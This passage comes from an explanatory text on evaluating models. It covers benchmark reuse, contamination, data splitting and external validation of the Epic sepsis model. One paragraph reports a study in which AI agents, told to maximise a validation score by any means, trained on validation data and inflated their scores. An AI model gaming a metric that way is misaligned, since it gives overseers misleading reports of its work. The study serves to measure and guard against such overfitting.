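Sampling error was only about one point either way, so it can't explain drops of this size. The two remaining explanations are adaptive reuse and a difference between the old and new images. The newest models lost the least accuracy, which suggests that reuse was not the cause, because their designers had the longest record of earlier scores to build on and reuse should have hurt those models most. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test to about 1.7. AlexNet, one of the earliest networks compared, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet.

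Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracy. The old benchmark was therefore reliable for ranking models but not for estimating their accuracy on new photographs, even ones from the same website and a similar period.

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison, because the final ranking uses a private part of the test set that entrants never receive scores on. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final results of 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One exception was a contest to detect the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants, in which the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes this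 to the team's semi-automatic adjustment of parameters to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) charts other contests with wide gaps between public and private scores. For this reason, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, ranks them against the private leaderboards.

There are several possible explanations for why reusing a test set does much less harm in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who act only on clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Other explanations are that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand entries carry much less information than a thousand random lists of guesses, and that a test with many classes is harder to exploit. Entrants in an ordinary contest also have little reason to combine random guesses. These explanations largely depend on how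 people behave, so the good results may not carry over to other kinds of feedback or to people who are trying to game the test.

### Tuning directly on the test set

Some well-known models owe part of their published scores to hyperparameter tuning on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five benchmarks of images, signals and text. For each architecture, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and selected the best one, first by validation score and then by test score. They repeated this on 30 different splits of the data.

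Tuning on the test set raised every architecture's average test score. The gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with just 2,767 examples in total. The ranking of the eight architectures stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of nearly equal models swapped places. However, when only one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival that they should have ranked below.

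Fregonara and colleagues note that the gain was usually smaller than the variation from one run to the next. This is only partly reassuring, because averaging over more runs reduces random variation but not bias. Their search was also a mild form of reuse, since it chose each setting at random without using earlier results. They acknowledge that more adaptive methods could overfit more. Their results support comparing models that were all tuned on the same test set, but not using any of the scores to estimate accuracy on new cases.

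### Benchmarks that report many scores

The Ladder works because it ranks models by a single score. Benchmarks for language models often report a score for each of several tasks, and users can weight the tasks as they like. Suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. The first is best for someone who cares only about the first task, the second for someone who cares equally about both, and the third for someone who cares only about the second. Each model would count as an improvement for some users, so reporting its score would release new information about the test set.

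Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how many test cases a reused benchmark needs in the worst case, where a developer deliberately adapts submissions to earlier results. With a fixed number of tasks, the number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, $k$. Once the number of tasks exceeds a constant multiple of $\log k$, it grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32.

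They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that sent every question to one of two language models by a fixed random rule. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. After up to 32,768 submissions (2,048 for LiveBench), the attacker combined the rules that had earned feedback into one final router by majority vote. A "false winner" is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

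| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

In 250 trials per benchmark, the final router never came first on the held-out questions. Withholding small improvements helped, but less when there were several scores. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% with the overall score and 66.8% with task-by-task scores. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their attack shows that benchmark owners can't assume a table of ten scores will be reliable just because single-score contests have been.

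### AI agents that run hundreds of experiments

AI agents can now propose a change to a model, train it, check its score and try again hundreds of times without a break, which makes adaptive reuse much faster. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents eight machine-learning problems, each with one validation set, and kept a separate holdout that the agents never saw. The validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout, even after several hundred attempts.

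One explanation is that good strategies are simple to describe. In a test of this, a second agent summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, given only this summary and the training data, matched the original validation score to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The number of possible 32-token messages is limited, so a summary this short can hold little information about peculiarities of the validation set.

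In another experiment, the agents saw only whether each model had beaten the previous best, and they did as well as agents that saw the full scores. This restriction also makes it possible to bound the gap between measured and true accuracy. With 50 attempts, about 14 million patterns of answers can lead up to a seventh improvement. A union bound over these patterns, on 5,000 validation cases, puts the true accuracy within 4.7 points of the measured one. A sharper calculation gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the data set.

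The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, and a new agent working from a short summary could not reproduce any of those gains. Access to the cases led to far more overfitting than access to the scores, although the stress test also changed the instructions and used smaller or noisier validation sets for some tasks.

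Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, looked at individual decisions instead of final scores. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the system kept a change if it scored better on a fixed evaluation set. The simplest rule accepted the best-scoring change whenever it beat the current system. With 2,000 evaluation cases, this rule accepted about 13 changes per run, and nearly one in five of these made no improvement on 50,000 held-out cases. Under the worst rule, the share was 20.7%.

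Their alternative, REUSE, reveals to the proposing model only whether a change was accepted. It compares the two versions on the cases that exactly one of them gets right, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grows. It accepted about three changes per run, none of them false. Yet the final classifiers were equally good, with the simplest rule gaining 7.04 points over the starting system and REUSE gaining 7.02. False improvements were common but too small to matter much in this experiment. REUSE did show which changes were real improvements, which would matter more if every change had a drawback or risk.

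### Backtest overfitting in finance

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices to see how it would have performed. Analysts usually summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the volatility of that return. Many investors would consider an annual value of 1 good. For a worthless strategy tested on $y$ years of data, the measured ratio varies around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. With five years of data the standard error is about 0.45, so a single worthless strategy will rarely reach 1.

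Trying many strategies raises the Sharpe ratio that luck alone can produce. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average over five years, and the best of 1,000 about 1.4. To rule out luck at the 5% level, a single strategy needs a ratio of 0.74 over five years, while the best of 1,000 needs 1.74. Variations on one idea produce similar returns, so 1,000 of them count as fewer than 1,000 independent attempts. Readers can't correct for any of this unless the analyst records how many strategies they tried.

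As with any test set, holding out the last few years of data only helps once. Recht and colleagues could rebuild ImageNet by collecting more photographs, but nobody can collect a second set of share prices for the past twenty years, so a new test means waiting for new data. Even if a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 1, it takes about six years of live results to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is above zero at the 5% level.

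### Contamination in pretrained models

A large language model may have been trained on the test itself, whereas the discussion so far assumes that information about the test set reaches a model only through scores. Developers pretrain these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and often don't publish that text. Contamination occurs when the text includes test questions or answers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test sets.

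Even partial contamination can reverse a ranking. If a model would answer 55% of unseen questions correctly but has memorised a quarter of the test, it will score $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.55$, or about 66%. A better model that answers 60% of unseen questions correctly and has memorised nothing will score 60%. A private leaderboard does not prevent this, because the model memorised the answers before the contest began. The problem also affects forecasting, where a model's public pretraining data may include the time series that a team uses to test it.

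Outsiders can look for contamination in several ways, none conclusive by itself. If the developer has published the training data, outsiders can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test, but this misses translations and paraphrases. If the data are secret, they can give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence of contamination, but a model can fail this check and still have learned the answers in training.

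In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a more formal check based on question order. Many benchmarks have no natural order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. Without contamination, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. The check requires access to the model's text probabilities, and it can't detect contamination if the questions appeared in the training data separately or in a different order.

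The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. In the ImageNet replication, accuracy fell by more than 11 points on new images for reasons unrelated to memorised answers, so a drop on new questions isn't proof of contamination. A better sign is one model's score falling much more than those of models that did similarly on the old questions. The new set must also be large enough to distinguish a real drop from chance. A fall from 80% on the old questions to 75% on the new ones is about 2.7 standard errors with 1,000 questions in each set, but only 1.2 with 200.

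### Why "predicting" the past is not a test

Suppose a bank tests whether a language model can predict company failures by giving it news articles from 2023 and asking which companies went bankrupt in 2024. If the model's training text runs to the middle of 2025, it may include the answers. The test then measures a mixture of forecasting and memory, and the bank can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

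Look-ahead bias is harder to remove from a pretrained model than from an ordinary backtest. An analyst who builds a conventional model on data up to 2023 knows that it contains nothing later. A language model's information about 2024 is spread across its weights, so the analyst can't remove it by changing the date range or by instructing the model to act as if it were 2023. Replacing company names with codes helps only if the remaining details don't identify the company, but a product, a city and a revenue figure in an article often do.

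Text written after an event can also help a model predict that event without stating the outcome. Articles written after a crisis discuss the risks that turned out to matter and ignore the ones that didn't, so a model trained on them will give weight to the right warning signs. Its forecasts for dates before the training cutoff can therefore look good even if it hasn't memorised the particular case.

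### Private, fresh and post-cutoff tests

The main ways to keep a test out of the training data are to keep the questions private, write new ones regularly, or ask only about events after the model's training cutoff.

| Kind of test | Protection against contamination | Protection against adaptive reuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Good until the questions leave the owner's control | None if the owner keeps reporting scores on the same questions | Outsiders can't inspect the questions |
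| Fresh | Good if the new questions are not close copies of old ones | Good only while each edition is new | Editions may differ in difficulty |
| Post-cutoff | Strongest, because the outcomes didn't exist when training ended | Good if each outcome is used once | Few cases, and a wait for the outcomes |

Test sets are hard to keep private. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network, because the company that runs the model then has the questions. The test data for a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes leaked when a few teams found a research paper that had described the data with summary statistics and a graph. Under the strict rule, nobody may use the questions twice, so other researchers can't reproduce a result on them. Sculley and colleagues accept this and argue for a steady supply of new contests.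 Most of them worked for Kaggle, which hosts such contests, but their reasoning doesn't depend on who supplies the questions.

Fresh questions don't solve the problem of reuse. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly to limit contamination, but Allouah and Duchi still produced false winners in at least 76% of trials on a fixed snapshot of it. Fregonara and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale with CIFAR-10. When they scored models tuned on the test data on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the advantage from tuning disappeared. Tuning directly on the new images raised the score on those images by about 0.4 points, so the replacement test had begun to lose validity as well.

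Tests on data collected after a model's training cutoff give the clearest evidence about forecasting. Bertran and colleagues say such data would settle whether their agents had memorised parts of the validation sets. However, a developer may have added newer text during later rounds of training, and a model with access to a search engine can look up the outcome, so testers need to run the forecasts before the events happen and store them with a date.

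The number of cases also limits what the test can show. With 200 resolved yes-or-no forecasts and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval is about 6 percentage points either way, and wider if many of the outcomes depend on the same event. A test this small can show that a model's apparent skill was mostly memory, but it can't rank two good forecasters. Once the outcomes are on the web, they may be in the next model's training data, so the test may not be valid for that model.

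## How should data be split when cases are related in time, space or groups?

Whatever will be new to a model in use should also be new to it in the test. A hospital that will apply a model to new patients needs to test it on patients who don't appear in the training data. A lender entering a new region needs to test its model on whole regions that are missing from the training data. Questions about events after a language model's training cutoff are a fair test because those events are new to the model, as future events will be when people use it.

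A random split is appropriate when cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). But many data sets contain related cases, such as several scans of one patient or measurements from consecutive days or neighbouring fields. A random split then puts some of these related cases in the training set and others in the test set. The test score therefore measures accuracy on cases related to the training data, which is usually higher than accuracy on unrelated cases.

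| What will be new in use | How to split |
|---|---|
| A person | Grouped folds, with all of a person's records in one fold |
| A hospital, branch or data source | Leave out one whole site at a time |
| A later period | Train on the past and test on the future, with a gap between them |
| A place on a map | Spatial blocks, or folds that match the distances the model will face |

### Recognising the person

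Suppose a clinic has ten recordings from each of 100 people, labels each person ill or healthy by coin flip, and finds that each person's recordings resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's. In random five-fold cross-validation, the chance that a test recording has no other recording of the same person in the training folds is below one in a million. A nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right almost every time in cross-validation but only half the time on new people, because it has matched people to their labels and learned nothing about illness.

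Grouped folds prevent this:

1. Assign each person, with all their records, to one of $k$ folds, keeping the folds similar in size and in their share of positive cases.
2. Cross-validate as usual, and use grouped folds in the inner loop too if there are hyperparameters to tune.
3. Average the losses within each person, then across people.
4. Base the confidence interval on the number of people, not the number of recordings.

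*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) measured the effect on walking recordings from 165 people, some with Parkinson's disease. Each model used 1.28 seconds of force readings from under the feet to predict a 0.32-second stretch that began 0.16 seconds later. The table gives the squared error divided by the variance of the training data, so lower is better.

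| Split | What training and test data share | Simple network | Recurrent network (GRU) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Overlapping stretches of signal | 0.1460 | 0.1227 | 0.1442 |
| Separate blocks of each recording | The same recording, but no signal | 0.1572 | 0.1393 | 0.1598 |
| New people | No people | 0.1755 | 0.1961 | 0.1763 |

Overlapping signal explains less than a quarter of the GRU's rise in error. A team that compared the three networks on random windows would have chosen the GRU, which was the worst of them on new people.

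The remaining rise could come from familiarity with the recording or with the person. To separate them, Subramanian took the 54 people who had at least two recordings and tested on a recording that was entirely absent from training. The GRU's error was 0.2177 when the person was new and 0.1556 when the training data included another recording of the same person. Familiarity with the person therefore helps, but it is less clear how. The networks' internal representations did not match recordings of the same person significantly better than chance.

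The lower error estimate is sometimes the right one to report. If a wearable device will learn from its owner before making predictions, the right test uses later recordings of people already in the training data. Grouped folds would make such a device look worse than it is.

### Leaving out a whole site

When data come from several hospitals, the equivalent procedure is leave-one-site-out cross-validation, which medical statisticians call internal-external cross-validation. Royston, Parmar and Sylvester introduced it in 2004 for combining studies of bladder cancer.

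1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Run the whole model-building procedure, including any tuning, on the others.
3. Test the resulting model on the hospital set aside.
4. Repeat for every hospital, and report each result as well as the average.
5. Build the final model on the data from all the hospitals.

The spread between hospitals matters as much as the average. Suppose six hospitals give AUCs of 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.66. The average is 0.77, but if hospitals vary roughly normally, a 95% prediction interval for a seventh runs from about 0.61 to 0.94. With only six hospitals, the interval stays wide however many patients each has. The hospitals may share a country, a decade or a records system, so the procedure doesn't replace tests on newly collected data, which the next section covers.

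Testing a model on a new source can increase its error slightly or substantially. Subramanian's recordings came from three separate studies, and holding out each study in turn raised the error by only 4% to 9% compared with testing on new people from the same studies. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a much larger effect with classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets. Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and separate test sets from the same sources gave 0.997. When Fomin held out whole data sets in turn, the AUC was 0.912, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across classifiers built on four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

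Eleven of the data sets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could score well on them by recognising which source a prompt came from. A conventional test set did not expose this problem because it came from the same sources as the training data.

Groups can also overlap, which makes it harder to decide what to hold out. In *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design*, Maragno, Caserta and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict the cost of stocking spare parts for a cluster of Amazon warehouses that share one central supplier. Calculating this cost exactly takes between ten minutes and a day per cluster. They did so for 3,513 clusters, then retrained the networks with different clusters held out.

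| Clusters held out | Average $R^2$ | $R^2$ for purchasing cost |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 0.955 | 0.877 |
| All with eight or more warehouses | 0.919 | 0.853 |
| All that 19 randomly chosen central warehouses supply | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| The South Central region (the best regional result) | 0.785 | 0.674 |
| The Southeast region (the worst) | 0.343 | −0.209 |

A negative $R^2$ means that the networks did worse than always predicting the held-out clusters' average value. The random split gives such good results because the clusters reuse the same 246 warehouses. Each cluster contains at least three warehouses, so the average warehouse appears in more than 40 clusters, and a random test cluster is likely to resemble several in the training set.

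Amazon's planners use the networks to guide a search through new combinations of the same warehouses, and none of these splits quite matches that use. When Maragno and colleagues ran the exact calculation on 300 clusters that the search had visited, the $R^2$ was 0.84, and 0.74 among those with the highest predicted savings. These figures are for overall savings, so they are not strictly comparable with the table. The random split was too easy a test for this purpose, and the regional splits were mostly too hard because the search stays within regions that the training data cover. The regional results would be the relevant ones for a company about to expand into a new region.

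### Forward in time, with a gap

If a modeller splits daily weather records at random, the training set will contain the days before and after most test days, and the model only has to fill in the gaps. In *Machine learning validation*, training slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Luise, Kuehnert and Dramsch (2026) call this interpolation and describe it as "devastating" for forecasting problems. In their example, a modeller uses five years of data to predict whether it will rain tomorrow, training on 2018 to 2020, choosing among versions of the model on 2021 and testing on 2022.

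A single test year may be unusual, so modellers often repeat the test with a growing training set. For example, they train on 2018 and test on 2019, then train on 2018 and 2019 and test on 2020. Each model is tested only on data from after its training period. Roth's leakage experiments included too few dated data sets to show how much a random split typically inflates the score.

A chronological test set can also be split by how closely its cases resemble earlier ones. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) predicted the damages that the European Court of Human Rights awards, training on judgments up to July 2019 and testing on 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026. The model with the lowest average error, a set of boosted trees, beat a constant guess by 16% on the 1,000 test cases that most resembled earlier ones, but by only 7% on the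 rest.

Sorting by date is not enough when outcomes take time to observe. Suppose a bank predicts whether borrowers will default within 12 months, and the test period starts in January 2024. The outcome of a loan made in October 2023 will not be known until October 2024, so a model trained on that loan uses information the bank would not have had when the test period began. Purging prevents this by removing every training case whose outcome period overlaps the outcome periods of the test cases.

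Cross-validation on a time series may also place training data after the test block. An embargo then removes the training cases that follow the block most closely, because their inputs may contain information from the test period. Marcos López de Prado popularised both terms in finance in 2018. For example, suppose an analyst has 1,000 days of prices, predicts the return over the next 20 days from averages over the past 60, and tests on days 401 to 600:

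- The test outcomes cover days 402 to 620.
- Purging removes days 382 to 400 and 601 to 619, whose own 20-day outcomes overlap that period.
- An embargo removes days 620 to 679, whose 60-day averages still include prices from it.

The analyst loses 98 of 800 training days. If all the training data come before the test period, only the first 19 of those days need to be removed. Subramanian left a similar gap between blocks of the same recording. The gap was 3.52 seconds, twice the 1.76 seconds that one window spans from its first input to its last outcome.

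### Forests in blocks

Nearby places tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Spatial cross-validation therefore holds out whole blocks of a map. A buffered variant tests one point at a time and removes all training points within a chosen radius of it.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, compared random and spatial cross-validation on forest biomass in central Africa. They combined inventories of 11.8 million trees into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and trained a random forest to predict the biomass of each square from satellite images, climate and terrain. In random ten-fold cross-validation, the $R^2$ was 0.53 and the typical error was 19% of the average biomass. When they grouped the squares into 44 spatial clusters and held out one cluster at a time,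 the $R^2$ fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26%, close to the 27.7% error from predicting the average everywhere.

Most of the accuracy came from training squares close to the test squares. The $R^2$ was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of about 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km. A second forest given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data. The satellite and climate data could locate a square to within about 25 km, so the first forest could in effect predict a square's biomass from that of nearby squares. After random cross-validation, the usual check for spatial patterns in the residuals did not reveal this problem, because the predictions already reproduced the spatial pattern.

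### Is spatial cross-validation too pessimistic?

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that a map's accuracy is an average over all its cells, including the many that lie close to a training point. Leaving those cells out of the test therefore estimates a different quantity. They recommend choosing test locations by probability sampling, which gives every cell a known, non-zero chance of selection. As with an ordinary random test set, the average error at those locations is then an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, even if some of them are close to training points.

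One study tested cross-validation on a biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 km, treated as the truth. It drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest, and compared each estimate of the model's error with the real error over the whole map. It repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling layouts. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were spread evenly or at random. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in every layout, and the version with buffers did so severely.

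The distances explain much of this. With 500 random points in an area of that size, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest one, but the buffers kept every test point at least 350 km from any training point. The forest was therefore tested at distances that rarely occurred when making the map.

However, Wadoux and colleagues acknowledge that random cross-validation was too optimistic when the training cells were clustered, because each test point then had close neighbours in the training set while most of the map did not. Ploton and colleagues' inventories were also clustered, with large unsampled areas between them, so an $R^2$ of 0.53 is a poor guide to the model's accuracy in those areas. The two teams disagree mainly about the remedy. Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample, which is the best option where somebody can collect one.

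Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, doubt that anyone will collect a random global sample of variables that require fieldwork. Existing records are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within them around heavily studied sites. They therefore argue that the distances between training and test folds should match the distances over which the model has to predict. Random folds achieve this for a random sample, but a clustered sample needs spatially separated folds.

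### Matching the map

There are two ways to put this into practice: change the folds, or keep the folds and reweight the errors.

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, change the folds. Their method extends a slower leave-one-out version from 2022 and works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each cell of the map to its nearest training point.
2. Check whether the training points are closer to each other than the map's cells are to them. If not, use random folds.
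3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters, trying many different numbers of clusters, and merge the clusters into $k$ folds.
4. For each candidate set of folds, measure the distance from each held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds.
5. Keep the folds whose distances best match those from step 1.

The match in step 5 is the area between two cumulative curves, where $G_{\text{CV}}(r)$ is the share of held-out points with a training point within distance $r$ and $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ is the same share for the map's cells:

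$$W = \int \left|G_{\text{CV}}(r) - G_{\text{map}}(r)\right| dr$$

In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, the method gave reasonably reliable estimates for all five sampling layouts, and a smaller $W$ was associated with a more accurate estimate. With 4,000 clustered points, it cut the time for assigning folds and training models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

Reweighting keeps the same folds but gives more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas. Suppose 90 of 100 test points lie in a tenth of the map and have an average squared error of 1, while the other ten cover the rest and average 4. The plain average is 1.3, but weighting by area gives 3.7. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) tested this on maps of western Europe in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, a follow-up from the same group as Wadoux and colleagues. Weighting was less biased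 than either random or blocked folds, except when the sample was strongly clustered with large gaps. In that case, blocked folds came closest to the true accuracy.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, weight the test points to match the map in both distance and environmental conditions. In their simulations this removed most or nearly all of the bias, provided the test points covered the full range of conditions on the map. Standard cross-validation can overestimate error as well as underestimate it. It overestimated the error in their case study, a map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany, because the monitoring stations were not representative of the country.

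Neither approach can supply information that the sample lacks. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation with extra layouts. Distance-matched folds worked well until the model had to predict a region with no training points, where every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, underestimated the error. They recommend restricting the map to its "area of applicability", the cells whose inputs differ from the training data no more than the held-out points did during cross-validation. Within that area, the error estimates were more accurate. The area is much smaller with random folds, because the held-out points differ little from the training data. The high accuracy estimated with random folds therefore applies to only a limited part of the map.

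## Will a model hold up at a new place or a later time?

Leave-one-site-out testing imitates a new hospital using data the modellers already have. External validation goes further by measuring the finished model's accuracy on data from another place, period or population. Accuracy usually falls, though by widely varying amounts, and the fall can have several causes that need different remedies.

### Kinds of distribution shift

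A population is a joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which we can factor in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the risk for any given inputs, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a new hospital may have older patients than the one that supplied the training data, but a 70-year-old with the same blood results has the same risk at both. A model that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ perfectly would still predict correctly. Real models learn it well only where they have plenty of cases, so errors grow if the new hospital has many patients of a kind that was rare in training. Testers who know the new mix of patients can estimate the model's error there by reweighting the old test cases to match, provided the old data include every kind of patient.

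A shift in outcome frequency, also called label shift, changes $P(y)$ and leaves $P(x \mid y)$ alone. Sick people look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. The AUC doesn't change, because it compares a random sick person with a random healthy one. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right, can change a lot. Suppose a model's alerts catch 60% of sick patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. If 7% of patients are sick, 31% of the alerts are right, but if 2% are sick, only 11% are. The predicted risks also become too high. The repair is simple if the new frequency $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is known:

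$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

When the frequency falls from 7% to 2%, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 6.3%.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same inputs correspond to a different risk. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect a serious infection, while another hospital runs it on every admitted patient. The order is a strong warning sign at the first hospital but carries no information at the second. Detecting this kind of shift requires outcomes from the new setting as well as inputs.

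Moving a model to a new hospital usually brings some of each kind of shift. Even a careful attempt to reproduce the original conditions can produce a shift, as happened in the ImageNet replication.

### Kinds of external validation

A temporal validation tests the model at the same place on later cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained a model on about 250,000 patient visits to a Massachusetts health system from early 2023, then tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Accuracy did not drift from week to week. This is the easiest kind of external validation, but it reveals little about how the model would do at another hospital because the laboratories, record-keeping and staff habits stay much the same.

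A geographical validation changes all of those at once. A third kind of validation tests the model on a different type of patient, at the same place or a new one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside tests of the models that Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software, supplies to its customers. One model predicts whether an inpatient will deteriorate. At the University of Michigan its AUC was 0.80 both among 607 covid-19 patients and among 21,740 other inpatients, although the covid-19 patients deteriorated five times as often. In another study, its AUC among 500 covid-19 patients was 0.63. One successful test on a new type of patient therefore doesn't show how well the model will do on that type elsewhere.

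### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. The model was a penalised logistic regression, so model complexity does not explain what happened next.

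*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

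Much of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team measured sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two teams differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Michigan's result therefore can't show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital, because the outcome changed too.

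The timing of the scores matters a lot. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
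| Scores before the criteria and before any order for treatment or tests | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or tests for infection before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score often reflected a suspicion clinicians already had. This is the same kind of leakage as in the hypertension model. The AUC of 0.47 may overstate the problem a little, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients whose scores stop at the first test order have had little time to reach a high one. Even so, the choice of when to stop counting scores changed the AUC at one hospital by 0.40, far more than the difference between Epic's AUC and Michigan's.

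### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. This one is non-linear and uses boosted trees, where each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own past patients. To make the sites comparable, the study set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

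| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of visit, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
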